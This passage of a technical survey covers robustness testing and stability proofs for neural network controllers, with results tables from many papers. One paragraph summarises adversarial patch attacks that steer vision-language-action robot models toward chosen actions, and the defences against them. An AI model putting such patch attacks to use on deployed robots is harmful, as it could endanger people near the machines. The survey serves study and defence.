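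Fine-tuning a controller against an adversary may fix only the weakness that the adversary exploited. In one test with the simple controller, the adversary could push the robot sideways in only one direction. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the controller against this adversary, then trained a new one that could push both ways. The new adversary toppled the robot by pushing in the other direction. In a similar test, a second round of fine-tuning improved resistance on both sides.

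### Training against an adversary from the start

Adversarial training can also be part of the main training process. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between training the controller against a fixed adversary and training the adversary against a fixed controller.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with other methods on their simulated robots. Each entry in the table gives the average return without sensor errors, followed by the lowest average return under any of hundreds of adversaries. A smoothness penalty discourages the network from changing its action when the measurement changes slightly.

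| Training | Hopper | Walker | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,167 → 636 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 5,687 → −872 | 7,117 → −660 |
| Gradient-based adversary | 2,755 → 291 | 4,058 → 733 | 3,469 → −672 | 5,241 → 447 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 → 1,076 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 3,632 → 3,028 |
| Learned adversary, memory and smoothness penalty | 3,291 → 1,772 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 5,359 → 3,765 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

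Training against a weak, gradient-based adversary gave little protection, and on the hopper and the walker it was worse than ordinary training. The smoothness penalty protected HalfCheetah but halved its nominal return. The combined method performed best in the worst case on every robot, and its nominal return was at most 14 percent below that of ordinary training.

Adversarial training can fail to protect a controller against a new adversary even when it is of the same kind as the one used in training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) tested controllers against adversaries from training runs with other random seeds. Controllers trained against a single adversary did well against that one but very poorly against the others. Training against three adversaries at once made controllers generally robust to adversaries from other runs. In *Robust Policy Switching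 for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) argue that methods designed for a fixed perturbation generalize poorly, so they have drones switch between several robust controllers during flight.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* explains that an adversary of fixed strength may be too destructive for the controller to learn from or too weak to be useful. Its method adjusts the strength to the state so that the task remains possible. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) instead scores the adversary by the cost it causes per unit of disturbance. On a cart balancing a double pendulum, controllers trained this way had lower costs than those trained with the other methods at every force tested, including one stronger than any in training. The advantage was smaller on the easier single pendulum.

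### Robots, drones and cameras

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, tested adversarial training on a Unitree G1 humanoid. Their adversary is penalized each time it acts, so it learns to attack when the robot is vulnerable, such as when it steps from flat ground onto stairs. In simulation, the adversary reduced the success rate to zero for controllers trained without perturbations and for those trained with domain randomization. Controllers trained against this kind of adversary succeeded in 95.7 percent of runs.

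The improvement carried over to the real robot, which made 20 attempts on each terrain:

| Terrain | Domain randomization | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

The benefit extended beyond the adversary used in training, since these terrains were not adversarial attacks. A constantly active adversary was less useful. At higher attack strengths, controllers trained against it performed worse in undisturbed simulation than those trained with domain randomization. The selective adversary reduced performance less.

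Gains on other machines have been more modest. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), adversarial training increased a two-legged robot's average time before a fall by about 15 percent. *ARMOR* (2025) trains a drone controller to handle attacks on its sensors and reports no loss of performance under normal conditions. But *ASGARD* (2026), also about drones, cites earlier work in which adversarial fine-tuning only partly prevented attacks by a learned adversary.

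Adversarial training has harmed performance much more in controllers that steer from camera images. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) found that it introduced new kinds of errors in robots' behavior. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models on three tasks to see whether newer methods and larger networks would help. In the driving task, the networks learned to steer from recordings of a human driver and then drove a simulated car. No network trained with strong pixel perturbations could drive safely, even in familiar conditions. No adversarially trained network could cope with autumn or night scenes, which were missing from the training data. Across the three tasks, the loss in nominal accuracy was about ten times as large as the gains from the newer methods.

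One plausible reason for the contrast with the humanoid is that its adversary disturbed quantities that also vary in real use, such as joint torques and body measurements, whereas separate changes to thousands of pixels look little like a change of season.

In a more realistic, physical attack, the attacker places a printed patch in the camera's view, so the relevant size is the patch's area rather than the change in each pixel. Recent work targets vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker designs a natural-looking patch that steers the robot toward a chosen action, and in one version needs to observe only the model's outputs. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) design patches that disrupt the model's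 internal representation of the scene. As a defense, they train the part of the model that processes images to represent a scene similarly with and without the patch. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) addresses the risk that one patch could work against several models.

### When a search finds nothing

A search may find no failure because it is too weak. One falsification benchmark in Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tests a neural network controller against a requirement labeled NNβ. Random search found no violation in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each, and their language model found none with up to 100 simulations per run. Another tool, FReaK, which fits a simpler model to the plant and searches that model for likely failures, found a violation in all ten runs after an average of 31 simulations. On a different requirement for a neural controller, NNx, FReaK needed 192 simulations on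 average and the language model needed one.

A learned adversary can also do worse than a simple one. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) measured how long an attacker had to jam a simulated drone's control system to cause a failure. Against one controller, a learned adversary needed 0.65 seconds of jamming, compared with 0.92 for regular bursts and 1.83 for a greedy strategy. Against some other controllers, regular bursts needed less time than the learned adversary because the bursts happened to coincide with the controller's measurements.

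The adversary's training settings also matter. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested each controller on each robot against 2,328 adversaries with different settings, which took about 1,382 processor-hours. A walker trained with a smoothness penalty had a nominal return of 6,129, but the strongest type of attack reduced it to 401. The walker that Zhang and colleagues trained with a similar penalty had kept a return of 2,908 under attack. These were different trained networks, so the stronger search may not explain the whole gap. Still, testing one network against one set of adversaries is not enough to show how well a training method works.

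The same caution applies to the repaired ANYmal controller. Each adversary training run tends to settle on one strategy, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding every weakness. They also left the controller's 208 terrain-height measurements unperturbed. Its resistance at 5 degrees is therefore good evidence that it withstands the attacks they tried, but it does not establish a lower limit on the smallest perturbation that would make it fail.

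## Estimating failure rates from trials

Engineers estimate how often a controller fails under random perturbations by running many trials and counting the failures. This differs from an adversary's search for the worst perturbation.

### Sweeping one perturbation

In a perturbation sweep, the engineer increases the size of one perturbation in increments, runs many trials at each size, and plots the success rate to see where it starts to fall. Suppose every sensor reading in the running example has an independent, normally distributed error, and a run of 100 steps fails if |x| ever exceeds 1.

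| Standard deviation of the error | Average of x² | Runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | about 1 in 7,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 75% |

From 0.3 to 0.4, the average of x² nearly doubles, while the failure rate rises about 200-fold. A sweep that ended at 0.3 with 100 trials would almost certainly record no failures.

Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*, tested a single network that flies drones of many shapes. The network receives a description of the drone, including how each rotor's thrust moves and turns it. They introduced errors of varying size into one part of this description at a time. The network tolerated moderate errors in mass and motor response time before its success rate dropped. It was more sensitive to errors in the rotors' positions and angles,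 which change the directions of the forces and torques.

The four curves have different units (a fraction of the mass, seconds, meters and degrees), so their shapes do not show which error matters most. To judge that, the engineer has to know how large each error is likely to be on a real drone. Varying one error at a time also misses the effects of combinations, such as those that toppled ANYmal when no single perturbation could.

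A success rate can also hide which designs fail. With a correct description, the network flew 85 percent of 1,024 randomly generated six-rotor designs. It flew every design in a test with only upright motors, so the failures came mainly from unusual shapes. The 85 percent figure is therefore not the chance of success for any particular drone.

### Average, failure rate and tail risk

Suppose a drone must stay within 1 meter of its path. Controller A strays by 0.5 meters in every run. Controller B strays by 0.2 meters in 95 percent of runs and by 4 meters in the rest.

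| Measure of the largest deviation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 m | 0.39 m |
| Probability of failure | 0 | 5% |
| Value-at-risk, level 0.9 | 0.5 m | 0.2 m |
| Conditional value-at-risk, level 0.9 | 0.5 m | 2.1 m |

Value-at-risk (VaR) at level 0.9 is the deviation that 90 percent of runs do not exceed. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average deviation over the worst 10 percent of runs. B has the lower average deviation and VaR, although it fails in one run out of 20. The failure probability accounts for these failures but not their severity. If B's bad runs strayed by 1.1 meters instead of 4, its failure probability would still be 5 percent, but its CVaR would fall to 0.65 meters.

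Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, found that controllers with similar returns had very different failure rates. They trained controllers for a cart-pole and a quadrotor drone with four versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the four versions reached comparable returns on each system. Yet the controllers broke a safety limit in 2.6 to 13.7 percent of runs on the cart-pole and in 5.3 to 47.6 percent on the drone. Violation rate and lowest return also ranked the drone controllers differently. The controller with the fewest violations had a run with a return of 15, while another, with 8.6 percent violations, had no return below 285.

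### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a controller passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large, such a run of luck is implausible. Setting the chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the largest failure probability that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

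| Trials without failure | Failure probability is at most |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

When the number of trials, n, is more than about 20, the bound is close to 3/n. It is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Wei and colleagues use to interpret their 40 held-out seeds. The bound is exact for pass-or-fail trials, unlike the Hoeffding bound used to validate copied MPC.

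Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At a minute each, these would take one robot three weeks of continuous running. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Even a controller that fails on average only once in 100,000 trials has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in the first 30,000.

The formula can require far more testing than is feasible. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) considers a self-driving car that is worth deploying only if it causes fewer than one accident in 100 million miles. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the formula requires 300 million miles without an accident.

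The bound also assumes a single test. Curcio and colleagues require 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of runs fail, which by the same reasoning takes 459 successes in a row. If a controller fails the test, they train it further on the failed cases and start a new test. Each test has at most a 1 percent chance of passing a controller that fails in more than 1 percent of runs, but over ten tests of such controllers, the chance that at least one passes can reach almost 10 percent.

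### Twenty trials per condition

*A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot controller built around a simulated circuit of 136 worm neurons. It compares the controller with two standard imitation methods, an action-chunking transformer (ACT) and a diffusion policy, on a cup-pushing task with a real robot arm. Each controller had 20 trials per condition. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but the counts are enough to calculate them. The table shows three of the five conditions, with 95 percent Clopper–Pearson intervals for the success rate.

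| Condition | Worm circuit | ACT | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 18 (68–99%) | 16 (56–94%) | 14 (46–88%) |
| Lights off | 15 (51–91%) | 8 (19–64%) | 0 (0–17%) |
| Objects moved | 15 (51–91%) | 9 (23–68%) | 6 (12–54%) |

Confidence intervals can overlap a little even when a difference is real, so Fisher's exact test is a better way to compare two controllers. It calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the controllers were equally good. With the lights off, the worm circuit's advantage over the diffusion policy is clear, since chance would produce such a gap less than one time in a million. ACT's advantage over the diffusion policy is also clear, since chance would produce a gap that large 0.3 percent of the time.

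The gap between the worm circuit and ACT is less certain. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5 percent of the time with the lights off and 11 percent of the time with the objects moved. Chance would produce the gap between the worm circuit and the diffusion policy 1 percent of the time with the objects moved. That would be convincing for a single planned comparison, but it is weaker evidence as one of ten comparisons in the study. None of the differences is clear in the nominal condition.

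The trials also cannot show that the worm circuit is unaffected by the perturbations. Its drop from 18 successes to 15 could be chance or a real loss of 15 percentage points or more. If the controllers' true success rates were 75 and 45 percent, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would require nearly 50 trials per controller.

### The bound covers only what the trials sample

In the running example, the controller would almost certainly not fail in 1,000 runs of 100 steps with independent random sensor errors of up to 0.85. The resulting bound of 0.3 percent on the failure rate would be correct for such errors, but the constant error of 0.85 described earlier makes the controller fail every time. Random push tests similarly made ANYmal's simple controller seem more robust than it was.

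Curcio and colleagues' results show the same limit. Their method trains a controller until it passes the 1 percent test for a small region of starting states, then enlarges the region and repeats. Each first-stage controller, whether trained with or without noise, had therefore passed the test for the small region. On the cart-pole, the controller trained without noise could not stabilize the pole when deployed. On the drone, both controllers failed to complete a course in a more detailed simulator. The simulator's physics differed, and the course may also have taken the drone outside the tested region. The final controllers flew the real drone, and the one trained with noise tracked its course well even in the wind of a large fan.

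Curcio and colleagues recommend the size of the verified region as a sign that a controller is ready for deployment. The final region had 6.1 times the volume of the starting region on the cart-pole, which has four dimensions, and 224 times the volume on the drone, which has twelve. In both cases, the region grew by only about 57 percent along each axis on average.

### Importance sampling

When failures are rare, most trials are successes that add little information. Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then corrects for this by weighting each failure by w = p/q, where p is the condition's real probability density and q is the density used in the test.

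Suppose a drone crashes whenever a gust is more than four standard deviations above average, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. Estimating this rate with a standard error of 10 percent would take about 3 million ordinary trials. If the engineer instead draws gusts from a distribution centered four standard deviations above average, about half the trials end in a crash. Each crash is then weighted by the gust's probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one. This weight is 0.0003 at four standard deviations and smaller for stronger gusts. About 450 trials then give the same accuracy.

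The method is harder to use when a new disturbance acts at every step, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If the engineer makes normally distributed disturbances 50 percent larger for 100 steps, the average squared weight is about 100 million, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train a network to choose the distribution of the next disturbance from the current state. On a pendulum, the network learned to push the pendulum further in the direction it was already leaning. Runs using these disturbances included failures on both sides, while 200 ordinary runs contained none.

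The estimated failure rate is correct on average only if the test distribution can produce every kind of failure. If the distribution almost never produces one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, and the results won't show the error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) therefore combines importance sampling with adaptive exploration to estimate the failure probability for a set of starting states.

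### Learning from weaker controllers

Uesato and colleagues used failures from early in training to predict where the finished controller would fail. They studied a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing from a random starting pose. Of five trained controllers, the median one fell once in about 110,000 episodes, after training for fewer than 300,000 episodes. It produced too few falls to learn from, but earlier versions fell much more often.

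Uesato and colleagues trained a network on the earlier falls to predict the probability of failure from the starting pose and the stage of training. To find a failure, they drew many poses and ran the finished controller from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they drew poses at random, kept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and weighted the results to correct for this selection.

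| Task on the humanoid | Ordinary trials | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median of five controllers) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, 95% of the time | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The reduction in trials is much smaller for estimating a failure rate than for finding a single failure, because one weakness is enough to produce a failure but an estimate requires a fair sample of all of them. In a simulated driving task, the estimate took 750 trials instead of 11,000.

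The method assumes that the finished controller fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. A simpler alternative was to rerun the starting poses that had caused falls during training. For one of the five humanoid controllers, this produced no failures, because training had fixed those cases but not the underlying weakness.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. The reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances receive lower rewards. A run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty that increases with its distance from failure. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the method found several categories of near mid-air collisions in simulations of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and the results contributed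 to its certification case.

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) applied adaptive stress testing, which searches for failures, to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. In 400 simulations with random starting positions and varied clouds, the aircraft was never more than about 1 meter from the center line after 20 seconds. They then let the search change every pixel by a limited amount, and counted a deviation of 10 meters as a failure. A verification tool calculated the most harmful change to each image, so the search only had to choose the size and direction of the change.

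The search found no failure when image changes were limited to 2.7 percent of the brightness range. With a limit of 2.8 percent, it found a sequence of changes that steered the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps, and with a limit of 4 percent, it found one that did so in 11. The 11-step sequence was more likely under the assumed normal distribution of image changes because it needed fewer disturbances. The smallest perturbation that causes failure is therefore not necessarily the most likely to occur. The search does not estimate how often failures happen, and the accuracy of its ranking depends on the accuracy of the assumed distribution.

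### Risk verification

In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) estimate tail risk in one system and use it to bound the risk in another. They score each run as minus its smallest safety margin. A car whose closest distance to a wall is 0.3 meters scores −0.3, and a positive score means a violation. From many runs, they calculate, at a chosen confidence level, an upper bound on the value at risk (VaR) or conditional value at risk (CVaR) of this score.

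To carry the result over to a real system, suppose that its trajectory, given the same starting state and noise, is never more than Δ from the simulated one. No safety margin can then shrink by more than Δ, so

risk in the real system ≤ risk in the simulator + Δ

In the running example, a sensor error of up to 0.1 moves the state by at most 0.12. If an error-free simulation shows a margin of at least 0.3 in 90 percent of runs, the real loop has a margin of at least 0.18 in 90 percent of runs. When the gap between trajectories varies from run to run, the risk of that gap can replace Δ.

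Cleaveland and colleagues tested this on a small race car and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. In both tests, they used a more detailed simulator in place of the real system. The table gives CVaR at level 0.9 for the best race car network and for three underwater networks, which differ in the safety range used in training.

| Controller | Simpler model | Detailed simulator | Bound from the trajectory gap |
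|---|---|---|---|
| Race car, network 6 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.63 |
| Underwater, range 10 | −7.0 | −4.4 | 13.0 |
| Underwater, range 30 | −5.3 | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| Underwater, range 50 | −7.4 | −5.5 | 16.2 |

The bounds held but were too loose to certify any controller. Two of the underwater networks were safe by this measure in both simulators, yet their bounds were far above zero. Some check of this kind is needed because the network with range 30 looked safe in the simpler simulator but was unsafe in the detailed one.

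Some of the VaR results have weaker support. Adding the two risks is valid only for a measure under which the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks. CVaR has this property, but VaR does not. If 6 percent of runs go wrong in the simulator and the trajectories diverge in a separate 6 percent, neither problem alone affects VaR at level 0.9, but together they affect almost 12 percent of runs, which is enough to change VaR. The formula for bounding VaR also needs more data than the underwater test had. With 50,000 runs, it uses the 91.6th percentile of the costs as a safe upper limit on the 90th. With the 300 runs in the detailed underwater simulator, it would need the 106th percentile, which does not exist. An exact binomial calculation would have needed only about the 93rd.

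The gap is also hard to measure because nobody can replay the same gust on a real machine, whereas two simulators can run with identical noise. Cleaveland and colleagues also note that anyone with enough real trajectories to estimate the gap could estimate the real risk directly.

Newer methods measure the gap one step at a time. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) trains a network to bound the difference between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator, and guarantees that the bound also holds for states outside the data. The designer can then treat the gap as a disturbance. In the running example, a gap of up to γ per step displaces the state by at most 2γ.

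*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the idea to noisy systems and bounds the gap in the average next state. The guarantee for each state variable has a small probability of failure, and these probabilities add up. With twelve variables and a 2 percent chance of failure for each, the confidence that all the bounds hold is only 76 percent.

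### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If 19 past runs and one future run come from the same distribution, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the smallest safety margin. The future run therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of having a smaller margin than all 19 past runs.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) applies the conformal method to a controller that switches to a backup near danger. If k of N test runs are unsafe, the paper assigns the probability of a safe run a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. The lower 5 percent point of this distribution equals the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. With 40 safe runs out of 40, the upper limit on the failure probability is again 7.2 percent, so the conformal method needs just as many trials for pass-or-fail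 results. Unlike Clopper–Pearson, it can also give limits for continuous quantities, such as the margin or the path.

*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses conformal prediction to check whether a neural controller reaches its target without entering unsafe states. The paper assumes that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, which excludes a steady wind or a lasting sensor error. But conformal prediction requires only that the runs be interchangeable, so an engineer can include lasting errors by drawing a new one for each run. The errors drawn must be representative of those the machine will encounter in use.

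## Proving stability with margins and Lyapunov functions

Trials and adversaries test a controller one run at a time, so they cannot rule out failures in untested runs. A stability proof covers every run that starts within a region of states, as long as the plant behaves as the proof assumes. The simplest proofs treat the network as a linear controller when the state is close to the target.

### Replacing the network by its slope

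Close to the target, a smooth network acts almost like a linear controller whose gains are the network's slopes there. Automatic differentiation, which training already uses, computes these slopes exactly. If x is the deviation from the target, the loop near the target is

dx/dt = A_s x + A_N x

where the matrix A_s describes the plant's own motion and A_N the effect of the network's slopes. The loop is stable near the target if every eigenvalue of A_s + A_N has a negative real part. To find the gain margin, an engineer multiplies A_N by a factor and varies it until an eigenvalue's real part reaches zero. To find the delay margin, the engineer replaces the last term with A_N x(t − τ) and looks for the smallest delay τ at which oscillations no longer die out.

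Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, computed delay margins for 27 networks controlling a simulated drone that moved in a vertical plane. Such networks could also steer landers and interplanetary probes. The networks had one to nine hidden layers and learned from 11.8 million optimal state-action pairs. All 27 were stable near hover. The table shows some of the networks with 100 units per layer.

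| Hidden layers | Average error in the action | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.140 s |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.029 s |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.022 s |
| 6 | 0.006 | 0.091 s |
| 9 | 0.006 | 0.047 s |

The three single-layer networks were the least accurate but tolerated the most delay, with margins of at least 0.134 seconds. No deeper network had a margin above 0.091 seconds. Among the deeper networks, neither depth nor accuracy predicted the margin, so an engineer has to calculate it for each trained network.

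Margins calculated one at a time can also overstate robustness. In the running example, the loop tolerates a gain of 3.5 times the normal value when there is no delay, and it tolerates a one-step delay when the gain is normal. With the one-step delay, however, it becomes unstable once the gain exceeds 1.67 times the normal value.

The greater weakness of linearization is that it does not show how far from the target the result holds. A network that computes u = −tanh(0.6x) has a slope of −0.6 at zero, so it has the same linear margins as u = −0.6x. But its output never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so the region of attraction extends only to about 10 on either side, as with the motor limit described earlier. The region shrinks to about 5 if a weak motor halves the action, and to 1.3 if the motor delivers only a fifth of it, even though that reduction is still within the linear gain margin.

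Izzo and colleagues tried to estimate such a region for one maneuver, a sideways flight of 4 meters. They expressed the drone's final state as a seventh-degree polynomial in its starting deviation. All the coefficients were tiny by the end, so nearby starts should also reach hover. They estimated that this holds within a radius of about 0.1. This estimate compares only the sixth- and seventh-degree terms, whereas a guarantee would need the limit over all degrees. When they shifted every state variable by 0.1, the polynomial matched the simulated flight for most of the maneuver but failed badly at around 2 seconds.

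### Sector bounds

A sector bound limits the network's output over a whole region instead of its slope at one point. In the running example, let k(x) be the network's output divided by −x. The next state is then (1.1 − k(x))x, so x² shrinks at every step if k(x) always lies strictly between 0.1 and 2.1. This means the graph of the output against x stays between two straight lines through the origin. Any continuous network that meets this condition brings the state to its target, however irregular the graph is.

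For the network −tanh(0.6x), the ratio k(x) is 0.6 near zero and falls to 0.1 just before |x| reaches 10. The sector test therefore proves stability for exactly the region from which the loop settles. The dead-zone network described earlier fails the test because its ratio is zero near the target. The ratio rises to 0.1 at |x| = 0.06, where the state gets stuck.

A loop can fail the test and still be stable. For example, a controller might apply u = −2.3x when x is positive and u = −0.6x when x is negative. The ratio of 2.3 is outside the sector, but from x = 1 the state goes to −1.2, then −0.6, −0.3 and so on toward zero. Because x² rises on the first step, it cannot prove stability here, although another Lyapunov function could.

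### Integral quadratic constraints

To extend the sector test to larger plants, engineers write it as a matrix inequality. Let w = −u. A controller in the sector from α to β satisfies (w − αx)(βx − w) ≥ 0. The proof looks for a positive number λ such that

(1.1x − w)² − x² + λ(w − αx)(βx − w) < 0

for all x and w that are not both zero. The first two terms are the change in x² over one step. The last term is never negative for a controller in the sector, so the change must be negative. Since the left side is quadratic in x and w, the inequality holds exactly when the matrix with rows (0.21 − λαβ, −1.1 + λ(α + β)/2) and (−1.1 + λ(α + β)/2, 1 − λ) is negative definite. For a sector from 0.2 to 2.0, λ = 1.1 gives rows (−0.23, 0.11) and (0.11, −0.10), which pass.

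With several state variables, the Lyapunov function becomes xᵀPx, and a solver searches for the matrix P and the number λ together. Both appear linearly in the inequality, so the search is convex.

An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) requires a quadratic expression in a component's input and output, sometimes after filtering, to have a nonnegative integral over time. The expression can still be negative at some instants. The proof replaces the uncertain component with this constraint and shows that no signal satisfying it can destabilize the loop. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) lists uncertainties that IQCs can describe, including saturating actuators, time delays, parameters that vary over time and dynamics missing from the model. It also cites 2021 work by Yin, Seiler and Arcak that applied quadratic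 constraints to neural network controllers.

IQC proofs are conservative because they cover every component that satisfies the constraint, not just the actual network. Common methods bound each hidden unit separately. A ReLU unit, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, lies in the sector from 0 to 1. For the two-unit network that computes −0.6x, these separate bounds allow the ratio k(x) to be anything from 0 to 1.2, because they don't include the constraint that exactly one of the two units is active at a time. That range includes values below 0.1, so the proof fails even though the true ratio is always 0.6.

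Splitting the region solves the problem in this case. For positive x, one unit outputs x and the other outputs zero, so the controller is −0.6x and the proof is immediate. The same holds for negative x. *Robustness of Neural Network Controllers*, a thesis from Berkeley, takes a similar approach. It uses IQCs only for the uncertainty and handles the known nonlinearities by branch and bound, which splits the region into smaller and smaller pieces until a simple bound is good enough on each.

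Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Rational Neural Network Controllers*, replace the network's tanh with the function 4x/(x² + 4), which has nearly the same shape near zero. Its output y satisfies the polynomial equation y(x² + 4) = 4x exactly, so the proof needs no sector bound. They then search for a Lyapunov function by sum-of-squares programming, which shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The method also works for plants with polynomial nonlinearities.

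The replacement makes the proof easier but weakens the controller far from the target, because 4x/(x² + 4) peaks at x = 2 and then falls toward zero, while tanh stays near 1. In the running example, replacing −tanh(0.6x) this way shrinks the region of attraction from about 10 to 7.5 on either side of the target.

### Comparing the loop with a trusted one

Zenati and Aouf use IQCs to bound how far a neural loop can stray from a linear loop that engineers already trust. Both loops start in the same state. Let x be the state of the neural loop, x̂ the state of the reference loop, π the network and π* the reference controller. They split the difference between the two actions into two parts:

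π(x) − π*(x̂) = [π(x̂) − π*(x̂)] + [π(x) − π(x̂)]

The first bracket is the network's training error along the reference path. By the mean value theorem, the second bracket equals the network's slope at some point between the two states, multiplied by the deviation x − x̂. The network can therefore be treated as a linear gain that varies within a known range. IQCs describe the plant's uncertainty and the nonlinear part of the training error.

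A solver then looks for a Lyapunov function V of the deviation that satisfies

dV/dt ≤ |η|² − |z|²/γ²

where η combines the reference loop's command and state, and z is the difference between the two loops' outputs. V starts at zero and cannot become negative. Integrating over time therefore shows that the integral of |z|² is at most γ² times the integral of |η|². A small γ means that the neural loop stays close to the reference loop in this integrated sense.

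Zenati and Aouf's first test case is a simulated robot arm with one joint, controlled by a network with 13 hidden units. They replace the sine in the gravity term with the angle plus an error, which lies in a sector from 0 to 0.364 for angles up to 90 degrees. This gives γ = 0.040, which they convert into a band around the reference angle. They show that the simulated arm stays inside this band.

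The bound does not justify that band, because limiting an integral does not limit the deviation at each instant. A deviation of 1 radian that lasts a ten-thousandth of a second has an integral norm of only 0.01. Their second theorem bounds the largest deviation at any instant and could support such a band, but they drew the band from γ.

The slopes printed for the arm are also hard to reconcile with the certificate. At the target, the network's torque rises by 11.2 units per radian in the direction of the deviation, while gravity's restoring torque rises by only 10. With these numbers, a small deviation would grow by about 60 percent a second, and no certificate of this kind could exist. The arm followed its reference well in simulation, so a sign or scaling error in the printed slopes is a plausible explanation, but readers still cannot check γ from the published figures.

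The second test case is a 600-kilogram lander that descends through the Martian atmosphere using guidance developed for Apollo. A network with three hidden layers of 40 units learned to reproduce the guidance. Since the Apollo guidance is nonlinear, Zenati and Aouf built a linear reference loop that follows similar trajectories. The bounds γ were between 0.099 and 0.199 for the three position coordinates and between 0.012 and 0.024 for the velocities.

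In 100 simulated landings that began more than 8 kilometers away in one horizontal direction and about 4 in the other, the lander missed its target by up to 170 meters in the first direction and 460 meters in the second. These misses do not directly test γ, which limits the integrated difference from the reference loop rather than the distance from the landing site. Zenati and Aouf also plot one successful and one failed landing and report that both stayed within the expected region, so a certificate of closeness to a reference does not guarantee a successful landing.

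The proof for the lander also has a gap. It uses a single intermediate point for all three network outputs, but the mean value theorem guarantees such a point only for each output separately. Using a separate point for each output would repair the proof, though the wider range of possible slopes might raise γ.

### Training a Lyapunov function with the controller

A quadratic Lyapunov function may be too simple for a strongly nonlinear plant. A second neural network can represent a more flexible one. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* trains the controller and the Lyapunov function V together. Subtracting each network's output at the target makes both exactly zero there. Elsewhere, training penalizes every sampled state at which

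V(x) < ε|x|² or dV/dt > −ε|x|²

for a small positive ε. If neither violation occurs anywhere in the region, V is positive away from the target and always falls.

Random samples tend to miss the last few violations of the Lyapunov conditions. Between rounds of training, the method therefore searches for the worst violations, using gradient steps, a particle swarm or a network that generates candidate states. It adds the violations it finds to the training data and trains again. This resembles adversarial training, except that the search is for violations of the proof's conditions rather than for falls or crashes.

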